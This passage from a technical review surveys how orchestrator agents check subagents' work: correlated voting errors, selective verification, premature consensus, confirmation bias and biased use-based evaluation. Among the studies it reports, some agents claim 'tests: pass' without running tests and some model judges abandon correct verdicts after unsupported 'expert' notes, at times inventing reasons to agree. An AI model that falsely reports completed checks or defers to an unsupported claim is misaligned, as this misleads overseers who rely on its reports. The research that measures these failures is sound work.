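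| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error*, estimates from different small models | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

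The number measures how much independent information the votes contain, but doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six frontier judges, it rose from 1.9 to 3.8 because the two groups made different mistakes. The majority of all eleven was right on 91.5% of pairs, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On a second set of pairs, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

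A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of questions.

Voting across different models still usually beats resampling one model. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) generated 12 solutions to each problem with Qwen3-235B and compared ways of choosing among them. On 674 olympiad mathematics problems, the most common answer was right 65.4% of the time, and the answer preferred by a panel of models from different developers was right 72.6% of the time. On graduate science questions, the gain was only 2.6 points and could have been due to chance. Scores on that set and on a general knowledge set were surprisingly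 low for such strong models, possibly because of a grading problem, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

*LLMs as a Jury* also gives a formula for unanimous mistakes. It assumes that questions vary in difficulty and that all the models find the same ones hard. For nine models that each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with an error correlation of 0.5, the formula predicts that all nine will agree on about 59% of questions and be right on 93.6% of those. Two equally accurate models with independent errors would be right slightly more often when they agree.

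Designers who assume that subagents err independently can therefore overestimate a system's accuracy. Patel and colleagues at the agent software company Lyzr calculate that five subagents, each with a 5% error rate, produce a wrong majority only 0.11% of the time. They treat the errors as independent because the subagents use different random seeds and sampling settings. But if all five subagents share the same mistake on 1% of tasks and make their other errors independently, the majority is wrong about 1.1% of the time. That is ten times as often, and adding more subagents can't bring the rate below 1%.

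### Where shared mistakes come from

Subagents that run on the same model share any errors it learned, even with different random seeds. They may also share a prompt, so if the orchestrator leaves out a detail, as in the contract program described earlier, every subagent may lack it. Varying the prompts doesn't necessarily help. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an unsuccessful effort to make a model's errors on competition mathematics more independent by assigning a different strategy to each attempt, such as working backwards or trying small cases first.

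Subagents can also agree because they read the same page. In *ArcticSwarm*, Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent repeatedly on research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. One run retrieved 81 different passages on average. Ten runs together retrieved 362, compared with about 810 if none had overlapped. If three subagents take Ms Lindqvist's starting year from one outdated directory, the orchestrator has one source for the claim, not three. It can detect this by comparing the sources in their reports and checking whether one source copied another.

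Finally, subagents may see one another's answers. Later answers then partly repeat earlier ones, so an orchestrator that wants independent answers should collect them all before sharing any.

### Which votes to check first

An orchestrator that can check only some of its subagents' verdicts is sometimes wrong to start with the close votes, where the subagents seem least certain. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) work out when this is the case in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*. They used synthetic votes, calculated the results exactly from assumed error rates, and didn't test any language models.

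In the model, nine workers each vote on a yes-or-no question. In 90% of cases, conditions are ordinary and each worker is wrong 20% of the time. In the other 10%, a shared failure, such as all the workers receiving the same misleading document, makes each worker wrong 80% or 90% of the time. Within each condition, the workers' errors are independent. The orchestrator sees the votes but not which condition applies. It can replace the majority's verdict with a verifier's, which is wrong 2% of the time in both conditions.

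Without shared failures, the majority would be wrong only 1.96% of the time. With them, it is wrong 11.57% of the time if workers err 80% of the time in a failure, and 11.75% if they err 90% of the time. The share of wrong majorities at each vote, calculated from the paper's formulas, explains which verdicts are worth checking:

| Vote | Majority wrong, 80% worker error in a shared failure | Majority wrong, 90% worker error in a shared failure |
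|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6 to 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7 to 2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8 to 1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9 to 0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

At 80%, the closest votes are the least reliable, but at 90%, the workers are so often wrong together during a failure that unanimous votes become the least reliable.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni compare three ways of choosing about a quarter of cases to check. The first selects votes of 5 to 4 and 6 to 3, the second selects cases at random, and the third ranks votes by how much a check should reduce the error.

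| What the verifier checks | Final error, 80% worker error in a shared failure | Final error, 90% worker error in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Close votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Random cases | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Cases ranked by expected gain | 7.93% | 6.73% |

At 80%, the ranking also puts close votes first, so it gives the same result. At 90%, it puts unanimous votes first, then 5-to-4 votes, and does much better than either alternative. An orchestrator can rank cases this way only if it knows the error rates, so the paper recommends checking a sample of cases at every vote margin against trusted answers.

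The result also depends on the verifier. If shared failures always mislead the verifier too, and workers err 80% of the time during such failures, checking every case gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than not checking. The verifier should therefore get its evidence from a source other than the document that may have misled the workers.

Real votes won't follow the model exactly, because workers differ in skill and some checks take more work than others. Nobody knows whether a given group of subagents is closer to the 80% case or the 90% case. But the model shows that leaving unanimous answers unchecked can be a mistake even when the verifier is very good.

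When subagents have their own subagents, each branch should pass on its vote count, not just its majority verdict. Suppose three branches, each with three workers, cast 2, 2 and 0 votes for "yes". Two of the three branches report "yes", although only four of the nine workers voted for it. In the model where each worker is wrong 80% of the time during a shared failure, passing on only the branch verdicts raises the final error from 11.57% to 12.42%.

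### Discussion and premature consensus

If subagents discuss their answers before the orchestrator counts them, they can correct mistakes, but they can also come to agree without any new evidence. In Fu and colleagues' results from ChatEval, described earlier, far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Language models labelled the errors in each discussion, and people checked a sample. The agents settled on an answer too early (premature consensus) in 71% of the failed discussions, compared with 20% of a set of 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both sets, at 35%, so the failed groups differed mainly in how they handled their mistakes.

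Consensus errors increased in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. Increasing a group from three to seven agents didn't significantly reduce failures, and the larger groups lost correct minority answers more often. Access to a search tool helped much more, cutting the failure rate on two sets of research questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. The models were open-weight and mostly small. Early agreement may also partly result from questions with a tempting wrong answer, so the comparison doesn't show how many failures premature consensus caused.

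*ArcticSwarm* gives more direct evidence because it varied whether subagents could see one another's findings. Subagents post findings to a shared board, and the orchestrator can stop a subagent from reading the board while it searches. On 830 research questions with Qwen 3.5-27B, when a team's first candidate answer was wrong, the team kept it in 32.2% of runs if subagents could always read the board. With isolation, this fell to 22.3%, and overall accuracy rose from 78.8% to 82.6%.

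Even when subagents work in isolation, someone still has to compare their findings. Before *ArcticSwarm* gives an answer, it normally requires approval from a reviewer and from another subagent that has gathered evidence itself. Without its checks on candidate answers, accuracy fell by 5.9 points. A majority vote over separate runs, using the same number of tokens as the full system, was right on 62.5% of questions, compared with 48.4% for a single run. But a vote can choose only among answers that some run found. The full system correctly answered 41.0% of the 174 questions that none of 20 separate runs solved.

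### Comparing the reasoning instead of counting answers

When subagents disagree, the orchestrator can look for the step where their reasoning diverges. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026; presented at the EMNLP conference) describes a system called AgentAuditor that does this.

AgentAuditor splits each subagent's reasoning into short steps and merges similar steps into a tree. Subagents that reason alike share a path, and the tree branches where they diverge. At each branch, a model called the auditor sees the shared steps and the next few steps of each alternative. It chooses the alternative best supported by facts and logic, then follows that path to the next branch. The researchers trained the auditor on examples in which the number of supporters didn't reveal the correct branch, so that it wouldn't simply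 follow the majority.

In one example about ordering pizza, the majority was wrong. One line of reasoning mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes, and another counted a person named Kate who wasn't in the problem. Both mistakes were easier to see at the step where they occurred than in the final numbers.

Across four multi-agent systems and four sets of questions, AgentAuditor was about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting on average. The results on GSM8K show where the gain came from:

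| Method | Right when the majority was right | Right when only a minority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| General model judge | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

AgentAuditor rejects a few correct majority answers but recovers many correct minority answers. On these figures, it beats a majority vote if the minority is correct more than about once for every 24 times the majority is correct. The general judge rejects correct majority answers at a higher rate than it recovers correct minority answers, so it would beat a majority vote only if the minority were correct more often than the majority.

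All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and AgentAuditor's gains were smaller with stronger ones. With the strongest, Qwen2.5-7B, it added less than one point on GSM8K. AgentAuditor also needs at least one subagent to have reasoned correctly, so it can do little when they all make the same mistake.

Wang and colleagues' system, ProbeGuard, tests whether a unanimous answer can be trusted. It first checks whether the eight explanations support one another, since a correct answer should have a common reason behind it. It then searches for evidence against the answer, shows that evidence to the model, and has it answer again. Depending on the test, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. A change is therefore a useful warning, but the model kept most of its wrong answers. Using both checks, the researchers could accept about 55% of the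 unanimous MedQA answers with an error rate of 9.0%, compared with 13.4% when they accepted them all.

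## Why do orchestrators accept or reject results, apart from their accuracy?

Tests, judges and votes help only if the orchestrator uses them and lets them change its decision. Orchestrators often skip these checks or do them badly. Their decisions also depend on what they already believed, how a result is worded and who seems to have produced it.

### How often checking fails

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems into 14 types in three categories, using a classification called MAST. System design problems, such as agents repeating steps, made up 44.2% of the failures, poor coordination between agents 32.3%, and verification failures 23.5%.

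The verification category consists of stopping too early (6.2% of all failures), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), and checking incorrectly (9.1%). Some verifiers made only superficial checks, such as checking that a chess program compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess. Adding a check of the overall objective to one system reportedly improved its success rate by 15.6%.

These are shares of the observed failures, so they don't show how often agents fail to check their results. They also don't show how many failures better checks could have prevented, because a good final check might catch a mistake that began with a bad plan, which MAST would count under system design.

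Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, applied MAST to newer models that had to find the causes of faults in computer systems. Incorrect verification was far more common in failed runs than in successful ones:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
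| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Repeated steps, by contrast, were common in both kinds of run (71% and 59% for Gemini 3 Flash). But the gap in verification exists partly because incorrect verification is defined as approving an error, which a run that ends with a wrong answer will often include. The agents also worked alone, so the table shows how they checked their own work rather than a subagent's.

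*CLI-Universe* (2026) reports a similar pattern on command-line tasks. GPT-5.4 picked one main cause for each failed run, and verification was the most common problem for the leading models. Weak checks were the main cause in 36% of Opus's failures, and missing or incorrect checks in 47% of GPT's.

"Incorrect verification" covers several faults. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes three examples. One verifier approved an invented fact and needed to look at a source. Another repeated a wrong decision because it worked from the same inputs, so it needed new evidence. A third approved a solution to the wrong task and needed the original instructions.

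An orchestrator may also notice a problem and not act on it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists this as "detection without consequence". In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), where agents could consult stronger models, the most common errors in failed runs were incorrect verification and ignored input. Human reviewers supported the conclusion that the agents had received the advice but hadn't acted on it.

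An orchestrator sometimes rejects a result because a verifier crashed. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system for finding mathematical proofs that required unanimous approval from its verifiers and treated a technical error as a rejection. If three verifiers each crash independently 5% of the time, such a system will reject about 14% of correct proofs for that reason alone. An orchestrator should therefore record "the check did not run" separately from "the check failed".

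### Confirming that a subagent finished

Many systems confirm only that a subagent finished its work. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) distinguishes a coordination contract, which establishes that an agent followed the procedure and reached the end, from a verification contract, which establishes that its output is correct. In the paper's example, the software treats a task as complete, even if the result is wrong, when the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks remain open, and the agent has repeated its declaration.

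In another example, the software searches a report for the text "tests: pass" and takes it as proof that the tests passed. But an agent can write those words without running the tests. Romanchuk and Bondar made up these examples and give no data on how common the problem is.

For the company boards, signs of completion would include ten lists in the right format and a subagent that stopped normally. These signs are more informative when they are missing. Suppose 99% of accurate reports and 95% of inaccurate ones contain all ten lists. A complete report then has a likelihood ratio (accurate to inaccurate) of only 1.04, but an incomplete one has a ratio of 0.2, which is fairly strong evidence that the report is inaccurate.

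Later agents in a chain can turn a finished but empty result into a confident answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents that stated a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents in the chain had found any substantial evidence.

### An echo and an expert

Suppose an orchestrator answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. It asks a subagent the same questions, but accepts the subagent's answer only when it matches its own, and otherwise keeps its own. The orchestrator's accuracy will stay at 80%, however accurate the subagent is.

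One possible subagent is an expert that is right 95% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the orchestrator's. The orchestrator and the expert are both right on 76% of questions (0.80 × 0.95) and both wrong on 1% (0.20 × 0.05), so the orchestrator accepts 77% of the expert's answers. Another possible subagent is an echo, which always gives the orchestrator's own answer.

| Subagent | Subagent's accuracy | Answers accepted | Orchestrator's final accuracy |
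|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with independent errors | 95% | 77% | 80% |
| Average subagent with independent errors | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| Echo | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Ranking subagents by acceptance rate puts the echo above the expert. It puts the two independent subagents in the correct order, so the problem comes from errors that a subagent shares with the orchestrator. Even a perfect subagent would have only 80% of its answers accepted, because it would contradict the orchestrator whenever the orchestrator was wrong.

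The rejected answers are also mostly right. The orchestrator rejects the expert's answer on 23% of questions, and the expert is right in about 83% of those cases (19% of all questions).

### How models treat evidence against their beliefs

Real models are less rigid than this orchestrator. An early study, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* by Xie and colleagues (2023), found that models could be both open to new evidence and stubborn. When the researchers gave models a single fluent text that contradicted what they had learned, the models followed it 96% of the time, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). But *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) reports that the models also favored evidence that supported their beliefs, even when most of the evidence contradicted them. An orchestrator might therefore believe a single surprising report, yet choose the report it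 expected when several reports conflict.

More recently, *DERELAB* (2026) also found confirmation bias when models had to revise a conclusion after learning new facts. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. One apparent exception depended on the order of the questions. Qwen3-32B with extended thinking had almost no bias on one of the two types of reasoning, so the effect isn't inevitable.

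A belief can also affect which evidence a model looks for. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies this with a version of a classic experiment in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fits, but they won't discover that the rule is just "increasing numbers" until they try a triple that breaks the suspected rule. Similarly, an orchestrator that believes Ms Lindqvist chairs the audit committee should search for the current chair's name rather than for pages that connect her with the committee.

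A biased search doesn't always lead to a biased decision. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, had Llama 3.1 write supporting, opposing or neutral texts about a claim and used those texts to search for evidence. About half the evidence found with each kind of text wasn't found with the others, but the final verdicts stayed much the same. Llama 3.1 is an old model, and the claims were public ones, for which the different searches may have found equally good evidence.

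### Order and length

The order and length of outputs can sway a judge's choice, and the order of an investigation also matters. When Jha and colleagues rearranged their agents' investigations to follow the path from symptom to cause, without adding information, the share of cases that most runs diagnosed correctly improved by 14% to 70%, depending on the model. They conclude that early mistaken beliefs persisted as new evidence came in.

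The agents rarely ignored evidence they had retrieved, and more often failed to retrieve the relevant evidence at all. The first report an orchestrator receives may therefore matter mainly because it affects what the orchestrator delegates next. If that report attributes a fault to a database, the orchestrator may send its remaining subagents to examine the database.

### Confident wording and claimed authority

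Confident wording can affect even a judge that has examined the work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether agents had completed their tasks. The judges could inspect files, query databases and run code. The researchers took the majority verdict from three attempts, then repeated the process with a note that claimed, without evidence, that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict.

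The false notes led the judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and which of the five sets of tasks was used. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had reached a new system, but still failed the run because of the note. The two Claude judges reached the right conclusion and then overrode it in 67% and 75% of their wrong reversals. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented a reason to agree with the note.

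Brown and colleagues then varied the note, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify errors in failed runs. The effect grew steadily as the wording changed from "might" to "definitely". Stating that an error was present had more effect than asking the judge to check for it. The note's length probably mattered little, because a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of equal length.

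In the success-or-failure test, even a remark whose author admitted to having "only skimmed" the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts. On four of the five sets of tasks, false notes claiming failure did more damage than false notes claiming success. An orchestrator that asks a checker to confirm that a subagent's work looks wrong may therefore lead the checker to reject correct work. If the subagent has listed a company's directors from a filing, for example, it would be safer to ask the checker which directors the filing lists.

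The source's apparent identity can matter too. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the note had the most effect when it cited a domain expert and the least when it cited an earlier model judge. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that who supposedly held a belief (human experts, friends or other models) could matter more than the information the belief provided. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that a subagent's displayed identity can influence how much authority an orchestrator gives it.

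### Trusting a subagent too much

Undue deference, the opposite of confirmation bias, occurs when an orchestrator gives up a correct answer because a subagent contradicts it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five models on five sets of questions. Each model answered from evidence, such as text passages or the structure of a database, with or without a message from an earlier agent. A question counted as solvable if the model answered it correctly from the evidence alone in at least two of three attempts.

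Seeing an earlier agent's message turned a model's right answer into a wrong one in 297 of 2,667 solvable cases (11.1%). The rate was 32% for the worst combination of model and question set. Many of the 2,667 cases appear to include a correct message, so the rate for wrong messages alone is probably higher. In 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined, the model had copied the earlier agent's wrong answer.

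On database questions, GPT-4o-mini lost 17 correct answers after seeing the message but only 2 when it answered again without it, so answering a second time did not explain the losses. Changing the message's label from a teammate's work to "unverified tool output", or removing the label, made no significant difference. This does not necessarily contradict Brown and colleagues' finding about experts, because none of these labels claimed much authority and the messages contained reasoning as well as a conclusion.

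Models seem to defer more when they are less able to answer by themselves. *Three Regimes* cites a study in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly from its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when it saw highly plausible contradictory text. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested 12 models on nine tasks and found that each tended to follow a group most on the tasks that the other models found hardest. The six models that, working alone, solved at least 70% of the problems followed the group 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Asch's 1951 experiment on group pressure.

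Following subagents on a hard question makes sense if they know more, but subagents that run on the same model as the orchestrator will probably find the same questions hard. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites evidence that models are easier to mislead than to correct: other agents' agreement on a wrong answer increased harmful changes more than their agreement on a correct answer increased helpful ones.

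### When a prior belief should count

An orchestrator shouldn't try to ignore what it already believes. If it has good evidence that a company has nine directors and a subagent reports 90, it is right to be suspicious. But such reasonable doubt is hard to distinguish from confirmation bias.

In the yes-or-no example, the orchestrator and the expert disagree on 23% of questions. The orchestrator is right 80% of the time if it always keeps its own answer, 95% if it always adopts the expert's, and 99% if it looks up the true answer whenever they disagree. Surprising answers deserve more checking because the check is more likely to change the result. When the orchestrator and the expert agree, they are wrong only 1.3% of the time.

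Bayes' rule can show when an orchestrator's doubt about a subagent's answer is no longer reasonable. Suppose the orchestrator puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of its own answer, then consults a subagent that is right 95% of the time. If the subagent disagrees, the likelihood ratio is 19 to 1 in favour of the subagent's answer. The odds become 19 to 4 in its favour, a probability of about 83%.

A biased orchestrator counts its prior belief twice by concluding that an expert who disagrees with it must be unreliable. If it lowers its estimate of the expert's accuracy from 95% to 70%, the likelihood ratio falls to 2.3, and the orchestrator keeps its own answer at odds of 4 to 2.3. The disagreement may be a reason to trust the expert less on later questions, but the orchestrator's prior odds of 4 to 1 already include its reasons for doubting the expert's answer to this one.

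An outdated filing or a missing passage can be a reason to doubt a result, and it should count equally whether or not the result is welcome. An engineer can test whether it does by keeping a report's evidence the same, reversing its conclusion, and asking the orchestrator to rate the quality of the evidence again. If the rating depends on whether the conclusion fits the orchestrator's belief, the orchestrator is biased.

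The orchestrator should check some expected answers as well as surprising ones, because a subagent that just repeats the orchestrator's view will never disagree with it. Unanimous votes need occasional checks too.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to have the orchestrator record its own answer and confidence before it sees the subagent's result. This records any disagreement and stops the orchestrator from later claiming that it expected the result. But it doesn't seem to cure undue deference. When Gong and colleagues had models answer before seeing the message, wrong messages still led them to change correct answers. Recording an answer could also strengthen confirmation bias. *Your AI, Not Your View* reports that models can become more confident in an answer just by choosing it.

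Another remedy is to judge the evidence without seeing the conclusion. For Ms Lindqvist, the orchestrator could give a separate checker the filing and ask who chairs the audit committee, without mentioning her name or the subagent's answer. Software would then compare the two answers. Gong and colleagues provide indirect support for this remedy, because they found that a conclusion has some influence apart from the reasoning behind it. When they changed only a message's final answer and the sentence stating it, the models' answers changed significantly in four of nine combinations of model and question set.

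Discarding the whole message is riskier. When the earlier agent was right, removing its message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. Gong and colleagues calculate that removal would help overall only if about 66% of the removed messages were wrong on one set of questions, and about 94% on another. An orchestrator should therefore hide a conclusion during the check, then look at it again.

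Brown and colleagues tested several remedies with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers' notes always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so they were true whenever the judge had been wrong and false otherwise.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned by the note | Wrong verdicts corrected by the note |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
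| Advice on judging, drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that overturns unsupported rejections | 16% | 29% |

The one-line instruction prevented most of the harm but also most of the benefit. At these rates, it improves accuracy only if the note is right in fewer than about 42% of the cases where it contradicts the judge. If a reviewer's notes were right in 60 of 100 disagreements, for example, the judge would gain about 11 correct verdicts without the instruction but only 5 with it.

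Those gains overstate how much the judge learned from the notes. Only about a third of its corrections came from better investigation, and the rest mostly from following the note. The researchers also knew which bias they wanted to prevent when they wrote the instruction, so it may work less well elsewhere. Gong and colleagues found no benefit from telling models to put the evidence first.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* cites a study of 23 models in which remedies generally made models better at resisting wrong answers but worse at accepting right ones. More reasoning improved both abilities on questions the models could work out, but the trade-off remained on hard science and factual questions.

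In Gong and colleagues' experiments, models improved most when told exactly where the earlier agent had gone wrong, less when given a general warning, and not at all when pointed to the wrong place. A checker that flags Ms Lindqvist's role as doubtful should therefore return the line of the filing that names someone else as chair.

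## Is it evidence of accuracy that a result was used?

A run usually leaves a record when the orchestrator accepts a subagent's result, cites it or builds on it. The number of these records is evidence of a result's accuracy only if the orchestrator uses accurate results more often than inaccurate ones. The orchestrator also has many reasons besides accuracy to use or ignore a result.

### The case for counting use

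Measuring whether a result was used takes very little effort. An engineer can see from any run which reports the final answer cites and which files later steps opened, even when the subtask has no test, source or known answer. They can collect thousands of these records in the time it takes to check a few dozen claims by hand.

The use of a result is also some evidence that it is accurate, because a competent orchestrator discards some errors. Unlike a judge looking at a single report, the orchestrator has seen all the subagents' reports, so it may notice that two of them give different years.

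Suppose subagents return 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true, and the orchestrator uses 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones.

| | True claims | False claims | All claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 720 | 120 | 840 | 85.7% |
| Unused | 80 | 80 | 160 | 50.0% |
| All claims | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 80.0% |

The likelihood ratio of use is 0.90 divided by 0.60, or 1.5, which is weak evidence that a claim is true and raises the odds from 4:1 to 6:1. Non-use is stronger evidence against the claim in this example, because its ratio is 0.10 divided by 0.40, or 0.25, which lowers the odds from 4:1 to 1:1.

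An engineer who checks only the used claims will find that 85.7% are true, which overstates the subagents' accuracy by 5.7 points. The engineer will also miss the 80 true claims the orchestrator threw away, so the orchestrator will look more careful than it is.

### Other reasons to use or ignore a result

An orchestrator may ignore an accurate result because the result doesn't bear on the question, arrived after the orchestrator had drafted the answer, or buried the facts in a long table. It may also pass over a good report because another is slightly fuller, and it often uses a mediocre report when it has no other.

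Some accurate results look unused because they ruled something out. Suppose a subagent correctly reports that a database is working, so the orchestrator looks elsewhere and traces the fault to a network setting. The report helped, but the final answer may not mention the database, and someone counting citations would class the report as unused.

If these other reasons are unrelated to accuracy, they mainly weaken non-use as a signal. Suppose the orchestrator drops half of all claims at random and treats the rest as before. It now uses 45% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so the ratio for use is still 1.5. But 440 of the 580 unused claims are true (75.9%), so non-use is only weak evidence that a claim is false.

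Redundancy weakens the evidence more because true claims are more likely to repeat one another. Two subagents that read the right filing will return the same name, while two that make mistakes may return different ones. Suppose 300 of the 800 true claims repeat something the orchestrator already has, but only 20 of the 200 false ones do. If the orchestrator drops every repeat and treats the other claims as before, it uses 450 true claims (56.3%) and 108 false ones (54%). The ratio of these rates falls to 1.04, even though the orchestrator spots errors as well as before.

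### Checking only the used results

Medical researchers call a closely related problem partial verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mostly to patients whose first test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

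| Scan | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was normal for 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%. But three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction applies the cancer rate among the biopsied people in each group to the whole group. Two-thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal scans had cancer, which gives about 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. An eighth of those with normal scans did, which gives 50 among all 400. The scan therefore found about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%, while its specificity rises to 91%.

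For an orchestrator, use corresponds to the scan and a fact-check to the biopsy. Suppose an engineer checks half of the 840 used claims and a tenth of the 160 unused ones. Among the used claims, the engineer finds 360 true and 60 false, and among the unused, 8 true and 8 false. Pooling these results gives an estimate that the orchestrator uses 98% of true claims and 88% of false ones, a ratio of 1.11. Scaling each group's counts up to its full size gives the correct rates of 90% and 60%.

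According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a test's predictive values stay unbiased if the decision to verify depends only on the test's result. The 85.7% figure, which comes from checking only used claims, is therefore correct for those claims, as long as the engineer doesn't choose which of them to check on other grounds, such as whether they look suspicious. It shouldn't be applied to everything the subagents returned.

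Another mistake is to treat a claim as false because it wasn't used. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* discusses studies that give patients with positive results a better reference test than other patients, which makes the first test look more accurate in both respects. If an engineer checks the used claims against sources but counts all 160 unused ones as false, the orchestrator seems to use every true claim and only 120 of 280 false ones (43%). The ratio then appears to be 2.3 instead of 1.5, and the subagents' accuracy appears to be 72%.

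The correction is reliable only if the engineer checks enough unused claims. In Cronin and Vickers' example, only five of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer. If two had cancer, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%; with one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. An engineer who checks 16 unused claims has the same problem, because one or two different verdicts would noticeably change the result. The correction also assumes that only use influenced which claims the engineer checked.

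### Results whose outcome never appears

An engineer can still check an unused claim about a company's directors. For other results, nobody can learn the outcome unless the result is used. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains this with bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant, and judges don't release people at random. Researchers who want to compare a predictive model with the judges have no outcomes for the people who stayed in jail.

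If an orchestrator chooses one of two plans for moving a company's data, nobody learns whether the other plan would have worked. If the chosen plan fails, the failure counts against the subagent that wrote it, but a rejected plan never counts against anyone. The orchestrator may be able to try a rejected code change in a separate copy of the project, but it can't test a rejected email to a customer without sending it.

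Selective labels also make it hard to test a better orchestrator on old records. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the researchers want to improve. A new orchestrator might recover many of the 80 true claims in the example, but it will get no credit for them if the records contain outcomes only for used claims.

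*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard statistical adjustments for selection often fail, even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. For example, if an orchestrator always rejects claims from online forums, its records contain no used forum claims from which to estimate how accurate the rejected ones were.

The method proposed for the bail problem relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. Similarly, an engineer could run a strict and a lenient orchestrator on comparable tasks. The lenient one would use some results that the strict one would have rejected, so the engineer could see their outcomes. The outcomes of results that both reject would remain unknown.

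### What clicks show about search results

Search engines have a very similar problem with clicks, which are free, plentiful and affected by much more than the quality of the page. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, start from a simple model:

probability of a click = probability that the user looks at the result × probability of a click once the user has looked

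Whether a user sees a result depends mostly on its position. A missing click therefore doesn't show that a page is irrelevant, because the user may never have seen it.

The researchers simulated clicks on search results that people had already rated for relevance. The simulated users looked at the tenth result only 10% of the time, and about a third of all clicks were on irrelevant pages. A ranking method that counted every click equally hardly improved with more data. Another method divided each click's weight by the probability that the user had looked at that position, so a click on the tenth result counted ten times as much as a click on the first. With enough clicks, this method ranked pages nearly as well as one trained on the human ratings. With few clicks, the unweighted method did better, because large weights make results from a small sample unstable.

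Joachims and colleagues estimated how often users of a real search engine looked at each position by swapping the top result with a randomly chosen one from the first 21 and measuring how many clicks the top result lost. An engineer could shuffle the order in which subagents' reports reach the orchestrator. If the orchestrator uses a report 80% of the time when it arrives first and 40% when it arrives fifth, position explains a large part of its use.

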